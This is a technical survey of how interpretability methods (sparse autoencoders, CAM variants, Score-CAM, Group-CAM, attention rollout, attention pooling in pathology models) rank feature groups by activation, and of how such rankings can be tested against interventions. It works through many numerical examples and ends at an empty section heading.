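# Validating attention and saliency rankings of feature groups based on activation levels

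## What is being ranked and what importance means

Researchers often explain a neural network's prediction by pointing to whatever was most active when the network made it. They sort the network's internal units, or the parts of the input, into groups, score each group, and present the highest-scoring groups as the reasons for the prediction. For example, a pathologist might see a slide with the most heavily weighted tissue coloured red, or an engineer might see the ten internal units that responded most strongly to a sentence. Validating such a ranking means checking whether the prediction depends most on the groups at the top.

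### Features, activations and logits

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A feature is anything inside the network whose value a researcher can read off for a given input, such as a single unit, a channel, or a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In an image classifier, a channel is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces, with one activation for each location in the image. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. Many papers also use "feature" in a different sense, to mean an input variable such as a pixel or a patient's age.

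Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the model's activations in more readable terms. Its encoder computes a value aᵢ for each of many learned features, and most of these values are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations as a constant plus the sum of aᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is feature i's direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so a ranking of SAE features can miss something the prediction depends on because no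 feature captures it.

The network's final layer gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. A logit margin is the difference between two logits, such as those of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

A saliency map scores each input position for its supposed relevance. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) describes an early version in which the score is the sensitivity of a class's score to each pixel, computed as a gradient. Attention weights provide another kind of map. When a model averages over many positions, a position's attention weight is its share in that average.

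### Groups inside the model and groups in the input

"Group" can mean two different things. One is a set of features inside the model. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) flattened each channel's grid in an image classifier into a list of numbers, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, and grouped each channel with the 5% of channels most similar to it. They did this because several channels may respond to the same part of the picture, in which case switching off one of them may barely change the class score, however much the model relies on what they jointly represent. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024) also clusters channels, and gives each cluster a single map and a single weight, which is the sum of its channels' weights.

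The other kind of group is a region, which is a set of positions in the input. A scan of a tissue slide, for example, is so large that a program has to cut it into hundreds or even tens of thousands of patches. In the models that *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) examined, an encoder turns patch i into a list of numbers hᵢ, and a small scoring network gives it a score zᵢ. Its attention weight is αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the weights are positive and add up to one. The model averages the lists hᵢ with these weights and classifies the slide from the average. Pathology researchers then colour the slide by attention weight. *FOCUS* (2026), on a model for brain and spinal-cord tissue during surgery, presents such maps to examine whether predictions rest on meaningful tissue. It also groups highly attended patches by the typical pattern each most resembles and records the mean attention for each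 pattern, which amounts to a score for a group of regions.

Single pixels mean little to a human reader, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which is one reason to group features. The ranking then depends on which grouping is chosen. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes four channels that respond to animal fur. They can be paired by brightness, as two bright-fur and two dark-fur channels, or by hair length, with one bright and one dark channel in each pair. The activations don't determine whether "bright fur" or "long fur" is the group that should get a score.

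### Importance is the effect of a stated change

In an experiment, a feature group's importance is how much some output changes when we remove or alter the group and run the model again. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods follow this pattern and differ in three choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects into a score. A claim that a group is important is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output, the replacement value and the comparison.

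The choice of output alone can change the conclusion. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two small language models from Google and altered one SAE feature at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it. The table compares the results of altering, at the last token of the prompt, features the researchers had selected, random active features, and features from their adaptation of HalluSAE, an earlier error-detection method.

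| Features altered | Mean absolute change in logit margin | Mean absolute change in probability of the correct answer | Wrong answers turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.154 | 0.0031 | 2 in 2,500 trials |
| Random active | 0.237 | 0.0039 | 18 in 9,950 trials |
| HalluSAE | 1.760 | 0.0052 | 5 in 3,650 trials |

The HalluSAE features are about seven times as important as random ones when importance is measured by the margin, but only a third more important when it is measured by the probability of the correct answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues detected no advantage in corrected answers. These results are consistent because, when one answer already has nearly all of the probability, the margin can change a lot while the probabilities change little.

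The replacement value matters because a running network needs some number in place of the one a researcher removes. Suppose an output equals 2a + 3b. On a certain input, a is 5 and b is 1, while their averages over many inputs are 5 and 0. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 3. Replacing a with its average changes nothing, while replacing b with its average still lowers the output by 3. The ranking reverses even though the model and the input are the same. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, warn that this choice has a significant effect on measures of explanation quality, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports the same for sets of components inside language models. Some rankings are more stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) computed one ranking of components in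 the language model GPT-2 small under four replacement rules, and its score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. Slide models avoid part of the difficulty because they accept any number of patches, so a researcher can delete some without replacing them.

How good an attention ranking looks also depends on what it is compared with. On BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides, Li and Su kept only eight patches per slide and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell by 0.077 with the eight most attended patches, compared with 0.176 for eight random patches and 0.018 for patches that a search had picked for this purpose.

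### Necessity and sufficiency

The BRACS figures come from keeping a group and discarding the rest, which tests whether the group is sufficient for the prediction. Removing the group and keeping the rest tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results. Li and Su write f(X) for the prediction from all patches. A subset S is sufficient if the prediction from S alone is within a small tolerance of f(X), and necessary if the prediction from everything except S differs from f(X) by at least a set amount.

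Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Each of two regions is sufficient but not necessary if a model can detect a tumour from either one, and necessary but not sufficient if the model needs both. Li and Su found that top-attended patches are often neither sufficient nor necessary. Averaged over nine datasets and nine model designs, keeping only those patches lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure in which every class counts equally, by 0.078, while removing them changed it by only 0.033. Redundancy explains much of this. On 72.67% of the BRACS validation slides, a search found at least two sufficient subsets of patches with no patch in common. A single ranked list cannot represent this redundancy, because it has to place one of two interchangeable groups above the other.

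Definitions of necessity also vary in strictness. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) fills in removed variables with draws from a reference distribution and averages the predictions. It counts a group as necessary only if removing it brings the prediction close to the baseline, which is the average prediction when nothing about the input is known. Suppose the baseline is 0.10 and removing a group lowers the prediction from 0.95 to 0.60. The group passes Li and Su's test at a threshold of 0.2 but fails the stricter one, because the rest of the input still carries plenty of information.

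Under the strict definition, if a group A is sufficient and stays so whatever else is added to it, and the full prediction is well away from the baseline, then A must overlap with every necessary group. If a necessary group B shared nothing with A, removing B would leave all of A in place. The prediction would then have to stay near its original value because A is sufficient and fall to the baseline because B is necessary, which is impossible when the two values are far apart. So if a slide has two separate subsets that are sufficient in this robust sense, only a group that overlaps with both can be necessary.

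Some methods merge the two measurements. In *FD-CAM*, Li and colleagues switch off a group of channels and record the fall in the class score, then switch off all the channels outside the group and record the score that remains, and average the two results. A middling average could belong to a group that is necessary but insufficient, or to one that is sufficient but unnecessary. Separate scores for the two properties can also run in opposite directions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports both as losses of confidence, so a low value is good for sufficiency and a high value is good for comprehensiveness, a common name for necessity.

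### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches what they expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgements of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

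They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Expert review of heat maps checks whether they are plausible. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists confirmed that the attention maps were consistent with tumour-relevant regions, and the paper rightly presents this as qualitative evidence. A slide model could put high weight on tumour tissue and still base its answer on something else in the scan. Conversely, if a model relies on a pen mark at the edge of the slide, a faithful map will highlight the pen mark, and a pathologist will judge the map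 to be bad.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which can be tested, for instance by erasing the top-ranked parts. They add that this use of heat maps assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption the two interchangeable tumour regions violate. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. No single check has become standard. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

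### Activation level and association with behaviour

"This feature is highly active when the model makes mistakes" can mean two things. It can mean that the feature has a large value on a given input where the model errs. This value is the feature's activation level, which activation rankings sort by. It can also mean that, over many inputs, the feature tends to be more active when the model errs than when it does not, which is an association between activation and behaviour. A feature that responds to the layout of multiple-choice questions may be strongly active on all of them, which makes it useless for predicting which ones the model gets wrong. Another feature may be active only before errors, but weakly each time. Studies of level are often cited as evidence about association, and vice versa, although the two can rank the same features in opposite orders.

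Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied association by using SAE activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. The predictions scored 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They took the features that best predicted errors, confidence and related measures, discarded those that mostly tracked formatting, and kept the ones whose directions aligned suitably with the answer logits. Altering these features in the text of the question and options moved the margin by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random active features. At the last token, altering them moved the margin less than altering random active features did, as the table above shows. So even a carefully screened association did not guarantee more influence than a random choice. Because they did not select features by activation level, the experiment does not show whether a more active feature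 matters more than a less active one.

Necessity and sufficiency also have definitions based only on association, which adds to the confusion. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that the probability of y given x can measure how sufficient x is for y, and the probability of x given y can measure how necessary x is for y. Computing both requires only records of past inputs and outputs, with no changes to the model or its input.

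The inputs that activate a feature may also differ from the effect the feature has on the output. Templeton and colleagues require separate evidence that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the activation produces relevant behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures both for thousands of features in two language models. Each feature has a list of tokens that its direction promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on that list, and the output score is the rise in the listed tokens' probability and rank when the feature is amplified. One feature in an early layer, which responds to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A later feature that promotes the word "hair" had scores of 0 and 0.81. Few features scored high on both.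 An activation ranking used to explain a particular prediction also needs evidence from removing the features that were active on that input, because amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt shows only what it can do.

To test a ranking of feature groups, we compare two groups, A and B, in the same model and on the same input, where A scores above B. We fix the output and the replacement value in advance, then check whether removing A changes the prediction more than removing B.

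## How activation-based scores for groups are computed

The common formulas for ranking feature groups start from the same activations but differ in what they multiply the activations by and how they add up the products. These choices alone can reverse the order of two groups.

### Raw activation, CAM and Grad-CAM

The simplest score for a location in an image adds up how strongly all the channels respond there. If Aₖ is the grid of activations for channel k, the score is Σₖ |Aₖ|, one of several versions in *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016). Another version raises each |Aₖ| to a power above one before adding, which favours locations where a few channels respond very strongly. Suppose three channels have activations of 4, 4 and 4 at one location and 9, 0 and 0 at another. The first location has the higher plain sum (12 against 9), but the second has the higher sum of squares (81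 against 48).

Researchers can also give each channel or unit a single score for the whole input. For a network that takes DNA sequences as input, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses each unit's strongest response anywhere in the sequence as its activation score. It also computes a relevance score by passing the output for one class back through the network and dividing it among the units. A unit has one activation score but a separate relevance score for each class, because relevance also reflects how later layers use the unit for that class.

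Class activation mapping (CAM) brings the class in through the classifier's own weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied it to networks that average each channel over all locations and then combine the averages linearly into class scores. If wₖᶜ is the weight that connects channel k to class c, the map is

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ Aₖ(x, y).

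Suppose a fur channel has a total activation of 40 and a weight of 0.1 for "dog", while an ear channel has a total activation of 10 and a weight of 0.8. Raw activation ranks fur first, but multiplying by the weights gives 8 for the ears and 4 for the fur. The weights depend on the class, so maps of the same image can differ. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Apart from a constant term and a fixed scale, the values in a class activation map (CAM) add up to the class score, so its ranking can be exact under some conditions.

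Few networks end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of three well-known image classifiers, add the averaging step and retrain. In most cases, this lowered classification performance by 1–2%.

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients as weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from yᶜ, the logit for class c, and compute how fast it changes as each activation in channel k changes. The weight is the average of these gradients over the Z locations in the grid:

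αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j).

The Grad-CAM map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aₖ), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. On a network built for CAM, the gradients are proportional to the classifier's weights, so CAM and Grad-CAM rank the channels identically. On other networks, the gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the current activations, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole channel. Averaging the gradient over the image also discards where it was large, so the map can highlight a location that had no effect on the class. HiResCAM, a later method, corrects this fault.

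Many newer methods change only the weights. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still divides each channel's weight by the total, adds up the weighted maps, then smooths the result slightly and enlarges it to the image's size.

### Score-CAM and the response to a masked image

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object to using gradients as weights because gradients can be noisy and shrink towards zero where the network's response has levelled off, even if the channel matters. A channel with a higher weight also doesn't necessarily contribute more. In their example, three channels had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. They tested each channel by keeping only the part of the image where it was active. The channel with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the class score the least.

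Score-CAM turns each channel into a mask by enlarging its activation map to the size of the image and rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1. It multiplies the image by this mask, runs the model on the result, and records how far the class score rises above the score for a baseline image. A softmax then exponentiates these gains and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. The final map is the weighted sum of the original activation maps.

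Because the softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, even a channel whose region lowers the class score gets a positive weight, though a smaller one. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that normalising the scores helped to separate classes. Without normalisation, the map for "cat" in a picture of a dog and a cat highlighted both animals.

The weight in Score-CAM measures how close a region comes to being sufficient for the prediction, rather than the importance of the channel itself. When the model receives a masked picture, all of its channels respond to whatever the mask leaves visible. If an ear channel and a fur channel are both active on a dog's head, the mask from either one keeps the head, and both channels get credit for everything the model finds there. To measure whether a channel is necessary, researchers have to switch off the channel itself. Ablation-CAM does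 this by disabling each channel in turn and using the change in the class score as that channel's weight.

### Group-CAM step by step

Score-CAM runs the model once for every channel, and a layer can have hundreds or thousands. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) reduces the number of runs by building one mask for each group of channels.

1. Compute the Grad-CAM weight wₖ of every channel for the class being explained.
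2. Split the K channels, in the order in which the network stores them, into G blocks of K/G channels each. The default is G = 32, so a layer with 512 channels gives blocks of 16.
3. In each block ℓ, add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: M_ℓ = ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ), with the sum taken over the channels in the block.
4. Set every value that is not above the 70th percentile of M_ℓ to zero, which leaves at most the top 30% of locations.
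5. Rescale M_ℓ so that its values run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image. The result is the mask M′_ℓ.
6. Combine the image I with a heavily blurred copy Ĩ, so that the picture is sharp where the mask is 1 and blurred where it is 0: I′_ℓ = I·M′_ℓ + Ĩ·(1 − M′_ℓ).
7. Run the model on I′_ℓ and on Ĩ. The weight of the block is the gain in class score, α_ℓ = F_c(I′_ℓ) − F_c(Ĩ).
8. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its gain, and set negative values to zero: ReLU(Σ_ℓ α_ℓM′_ℓ).

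Suppose the model gives "dog" a score of 0.05 on the blurred image. Restoring one block's region raises the score to 0.65, and restoring another's raises it to 0.15, so the gains are 0.60 and 0.10. A location where the first mask is 0.5 and the second is 1 then gets 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.40 from these two blocks.

Zhang and colleagues used blur because cutting a region out leaves sharp edges that can affect the model. The procedure took 0.09 seconds per image, compared with 2.46 for Score-CAM and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. With a single group, no percentile cut and a positive gain, the map ranks locations in the same order as Grad-CAM. Using more groups improved results on tests that remove and restore parts of the image, but going beyond 32 groups made little difference.

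Rescaling in step 5 removes most of the information about how active a block was. A block that peaks at 0.1 and one that peaks at 50 both produce a mask with a maximum of 1. The activations still determine where the mask lies, but how much it counts depends on the gain. Sorting the blocks by α_ℓ therefore ranks them by response to an intervention, and the success or failure of that ranking is little evidence for or against ranking by activation level.

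Blocks group channels by their order in memory, which has no inherent meaning. Channels 17 and 18 share a block even if one responds to fur and the other to sky. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and fast. Reordering the channels and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would leave every prediction unchanged, but it would change the blocks and could change the map. A block's score therefore depends partly on how the channels happen to be ordered. For example, if one channel contributes +3 at some location and another contributes −3, they cancel when they share a block, but the +3 would appear in a mask if they were in separate blocks.

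### Groups based on similarity or on words

A more stable rule is to group channels that behave alike. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) clusters channels whose activation maps for a single image are similar, averages the maps in each cluster, and scores each average by using it as a mask. It takes the highest-scoring cluster as the base of the final map and subtracts a second map from it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* clusters units whose scores are strongly correlated across many inputs. Clustering over many images shows which channels are generally redundant, rather than which ones overlap in a particular image.

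In *FD-CAM*, whose groups consist of the 5% of channels most similar to a given one, every channel has its own group, so the groups overlap. Li and colleagues also intervene on the channels themselves and leave the image alone. Their switching score is the average of the fall in class score with the group off and the score with only the group on. They rescale this score and the Grad-CAM weight to run from 0 to 1, and combine them as

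final weight = (rescaled Grad-CAM weight) × exp(rescaled switching score) − 0.5.

In this formula, a high gradient weight can outweigh a low switching score. A channel with the highest possible gradient weight and the lowest possible switching score gets 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A channel with a gradient weight of 0.3 and the highest possible switching score gets 0.3 × 2.72 − 0.5, or about 0.32. The first channel ranks higher even though switching its group had the smallest effect. Li and colleagues combined gradient weights with switching scores because switching scores alone separate classes poorly when the class in question starts with a very low score.

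In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) group channels by the words that describe them. They point out that a heat map on a bird's beak doesn't show whether the model relies on the beak's shape, colour or texture. For each channel, they collect the images that activate it most and least, and pass them through CLIP, a model that gives matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets, and this direction represents what the channel responds to.

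To explain a prediction, Zhao and colleagues multiply each channel's direction by its average activation on the image and by its CAM weight. They add up the results and choose a few phrases that together come close to the total, with a penalty for phrases that mean nearly the same thing. They then assign every channel to exactly one phrase, so that the average of each group lies close to its phrase in CLIP's space. For a picture of an American egret, the phrases included "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked", and each had its own map.

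The map of a text group is the sum of its channels' weighted maps, Σ wⱼAⱼ. Since every channel belongs to one group, the group maps add up to the ordinary CAM map. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* computes its cluster maps the same way, after dropping channels with zero or negative weights. In both methods, the grouping divides an existing score. A label such as "feathered" describes the images that activate the group's channels, and showing that the model uses feathers to recognise egrets would take a separate experiment.

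### From a map to a ranking of regions

A map assigns a value to every cell of a grid, but readers usually want to know about larger regions, such as a segment of the image or an area of the brain. Scoring a region therefore requires summarising the values of its cells, usually by their sum, mean or maximum.

Suppose region A of a map has two cells, both with a value of 5, and region B has ten cells, nine with a value of 2 and one with a value of 8. A ranks first by mean (5 against 2.6), but B ranks first by sum (26 against 10) and by maximum (8 against 5).

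Ranking regions by the sum of their values favours large regions; if a map had the same value everywhere, the ranking would simply follow size. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its maps are made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the units that contributed. The sum for each brain area was highly correlated with the area's size, so the paper adds two other measures: the sum divided by the number of voxels (the cells of a three-dimensional scan), and the ratio of a patient's value to the average value in healthy people.

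Division by size has since become common in this field. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, computed size-normalised scores for 100 brain regions and then summarised them for larger structures such as lobes and hemispheres. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* justifies dividing by size on the grounds that a little relevance spread over a large area may be noise, while a tight cluster of high values may indicate real damage.

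The right summary also depends on the test that will follow. If researchers plan to remove whole regions, the sum is the natural prediction of the effect, because removing a larger region removes more of the picture. If they plan to remove the same number of cells from each region, the mean is a better match. The maximum suits a claim about the single strongest piece of evidence, but one stray cell can determine its value.

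Averaging also lets negative values cancel positive ones. A region where half the cells are at +4 and half at −4 has a mean of 0, the same as an empty region. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), on models for pre-clinical pathology, avoids this by averaging the absolute values, which gives 4 in this example, but evidence against the class then counts the same as evidence for it. Methods that apply ReLU to the map discard the negative values before regions are summarised.

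A coarse grid also limits how small a region can be. When a 14-by-14 map covers a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail, so a structure narrower than 16 pixels gets much of its score from the area around it.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and many image models, attention weights take the place of activation maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a token, and adds a class token whose final state feeds the classifier. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For every position, each head takes an average over all positions, using its own weights.

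The quickest score uses the last layer only. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, who use such scores to decide which parts of an image a small device should send to a server, give the formula. Average the last layer's weights over the heads to get a table R, take the row that belongs to the class token, and divide the entry for each patch by the total over all patches:

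rᵢ = R(class, i) / Σⱼ R(class, j).

By the last layer, however, the position that began as patch i also holds information from many other patches. A high weight on that position need not mean that patch i mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw that raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer of a six-layer model, and proposed attention rollout to trace them back to the input. Each layer adds the result of attention to what the position already held, so they treat half of the new content as coming from attention and half as staying in place. If W_l is the table of attention weights at layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

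A_l = 0.5W_l + 0.5I and rollout = A_L A_{L−1} … A_1.

Rollout multiplies the layer matrices, which adds up the contributions from every path between the input and the top layer. If the class token draws 0.4 of its content from position 3 in the second layer, and position 3 drew 0.5 of its content from position 7 in the first, then the class token gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of its content from position 7 through this path. Im and colleagues write the layer matrix as W_l + I, without the factor of 1/2. This multiplies every score by the same constant, which cancels when they divide by the total.

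Abnar and Zuidema also define attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the top layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the weights along it are not multiplied. To test both methods, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on a model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the top layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

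Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the content at each position and how the rest of each layer changes that content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for propagation within the rollout calculation, not for the exact changes in the model's internal states. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens collect more attention whatever they contain. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before applying either method.

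Rollout also produces one map for all classes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class has the highest logit. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) finds that many methods for image models have the same limitation, even on pictures with several objects, and offers a class-specific alternative. Another option is to weight the attention by the gradient of one class's logit, much as Grad-CAM weights channels. Im and colleagues avoid gradients because they take a lot of computation for a small device. They multiply the attention matrices from only a selected range of layers, and report that this estimates relevance better than last-layer attention, full rollout or gradient-weighted attention.

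### Attention pooling over patches

Some of the slide models that Li and Su examined use attention only once, to average the patches. This design comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, who wanted a model that learns from one label per slide and still points to the patches behind the label. Earlier models took the plain mean or the maximum over patches, and neither rule can adapt to the data. Ilse and colleagues let the model learn the weights, with a scoring network that computes

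zₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ),

where hₖ is again the list of numbers for patch k, and V and w are learned. Since tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, they also propose a gated version that multiplies tanh(Vhₖ), entry by entry, by a second learned term with values between 0 and 1. This lets the network learn more complicated rules.

They hoped that on a positive slide the highest weights would go to the patches that make it positive, and called the weights a proxy for patch-level scores. Training does not enforce this. A weight sets how much a patch contributes to the average, and the classifier then determines whether that contribution counts for or against each diagnosis. In a model with a single set of weights, a patch of healthy tissue could rank first because it helps rule out cancer.

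Because the weights add up to one, they also depend on the number of patches. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the average weight is 0.0001. If a scanner captured a tumour twice, each copy of a tumour patch would get a smaller weight than a single copy would, although the evidence for cancer would be no weaker. Comparing weights between slides is therefore risky. Within a slide, the choice between sum and mean matters as much as it does for brain areas, because a sum gives a region's share of all attention and a mean gives its attention per patch.

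### SAE features pooled over tokens

An SAE feature has a separate activation at every token, so scoring a whole text requires pooling over tokens. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which predicts earnings surprises from conference call transcripts, adds up each feature's activations over as many as 20,000 tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) first keeps only the N strongest features at each token, then adds up their activations. This removes features that are always active but never among the strongest.

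A feature with an activation of 10 on one token and zero elsewhere has a higher maximum than a feature with an activation of 0.5 on each of 100 tokens (10 versus 0.5), but a lower sum (10 versus 50). *Latent Terms* (2026) found that the maximum performed slightly but consistently worse than the sum in document search, and suggests that the maximum discards repeated weak activations that carry useful evidence. This result does not establish which score better identifies the features a language model's prediction depends on. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) records both the mean and the maximum instead of choosing one, separately for the prompt and the solution.

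The order of averaging and encoding also affects the score. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the model's activations over a stretch of text, then runs the SAE once on the average. Suppose an encoder outputs zero for any input below 1, and a feature's input is 6 on one token and 0 on 99 others. Encoding each token and then taking the maximum gives a clearly active feature, but averaging first gives an input of 0.06, so the encoder outputs zero.

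Researchers can score a group of SAE features by summing or averaging the pooled activations of its members, though a sum favours groups with more members. Both scores also depend on how the features are scaled. Each feature adds its activation times its direction vector, aᵢdᵢ, to the SAE's reconstruction, so halving the activation and doubling the vector's length leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Unless all the direction vectors have the same length, a feature with a larger activation may contribute less than one with a smaller activation.

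### Class dependence and built-in interventions

The table sets out whether each score changes with the class and whether computing it already involves changing something and running the model again.

| Score | Depends on the class explained | Intervention built in |
|---|---|---|
| Summed activation | No | No |
| CAM | Yes, through the classifier's weights | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, through the gradient | No |
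| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes, on the image, one channel's mask at a time |
| Group-CAM | Yes | Yes, on the image, one block's mask at a time |
| FD-CAM | Yes | Yes, on groups of similar channels, combined with gradients |
| TextCAM | Yes, through the CAM weights it borrows | Only if the borrowed weights come from one |
| Last-layer attention and rollout | No | No |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Yes | No |
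| Attention pooling with one set of weights | No | No |
| Pooled SAE activation | No | No |

A score that ignores the class gives the same ranking for every class. If removing region A changes the model's "dog" score more than removing region B does, but removing B changes the "cat" score more, that ranking must be wrong for at least one of the two classes.

Score-CAM and Group-CAM test each mask or group by intervening on the input, which supports its individual score but not necessarily the map made by adding them together. If ten masks cover a dog's head and only one covers an equally important paw, the head is credited ten times and the paw once. Group-CAM also blurs the image outside each mask to compute its weights, and Zhang and colleagues blur pixels again when they test the finished map, so if the model reacts oddly to blur, both the weights and the test could be distorted in the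 same way.

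## When an activation ranking must match importance, and when it cannot

Whether an activation-based ranking matches importance depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. If the remaining steps only multiply them by fixed weights and add up the products, a ranking of the products can be exactly right. Later layers that apply nonlinear operations to their inputs, such as thresholding them or multiplying them together, remove that guarantee.

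### The case in which CAM is exact

In a network built for CAM, the logit for class c is a weighted sum of the channels' averages over all Z locations:

S_c = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖᶜ Σₓᵧ Aₖ(x, y) + b_c,

where b_c is a constant. Adding over the channels first and the locations second gives the same total, so

S_c = (1/Z) Σₓᵧ M_c(x, y) + b_c,

where M_c(x, y) is the value of the CAM map at that location. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

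Setting every channel to zero at the locations in a region lowers the logit by the sum of the region's map values divided by Z, whatever the rest of the map looks like. If Z is 100 and two separate regions have sums of 30 and 12, removing the first lowers the logit by 0.30, removing the second lowers it by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.42. Ranking regions by their sums therefore ranks them by importance. The same holds for groups of channels if we score each channel by its weight times its average activation.

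This result applies to the change in the logit when activations in the last layer before the average are set to zero. Replacing activations with their average values instead can change the ranking, as in the earlier example of 2a + 3b.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) extend the result to networks whose single final layer has a separate weight for every channel at every location. In these networks, the gradient of the logit with respect to an activation is that activation's weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums the products over channels, so its values are again exact contributions.

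Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all locations before multiplying by the activations. Suppose one channel has activations of 3 and 1 at two locations, and the score weights them by −1 and 5. The true contributions are −3 and 5. The gradients equal these weights and average 2, so Grad-CAM gives the locations values of 6 and 2 and ranks the first location higher, even though it lowered the score. Networks built for CAM avoid this error because each channel has one weight for all locations.

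### Large activations with small weights

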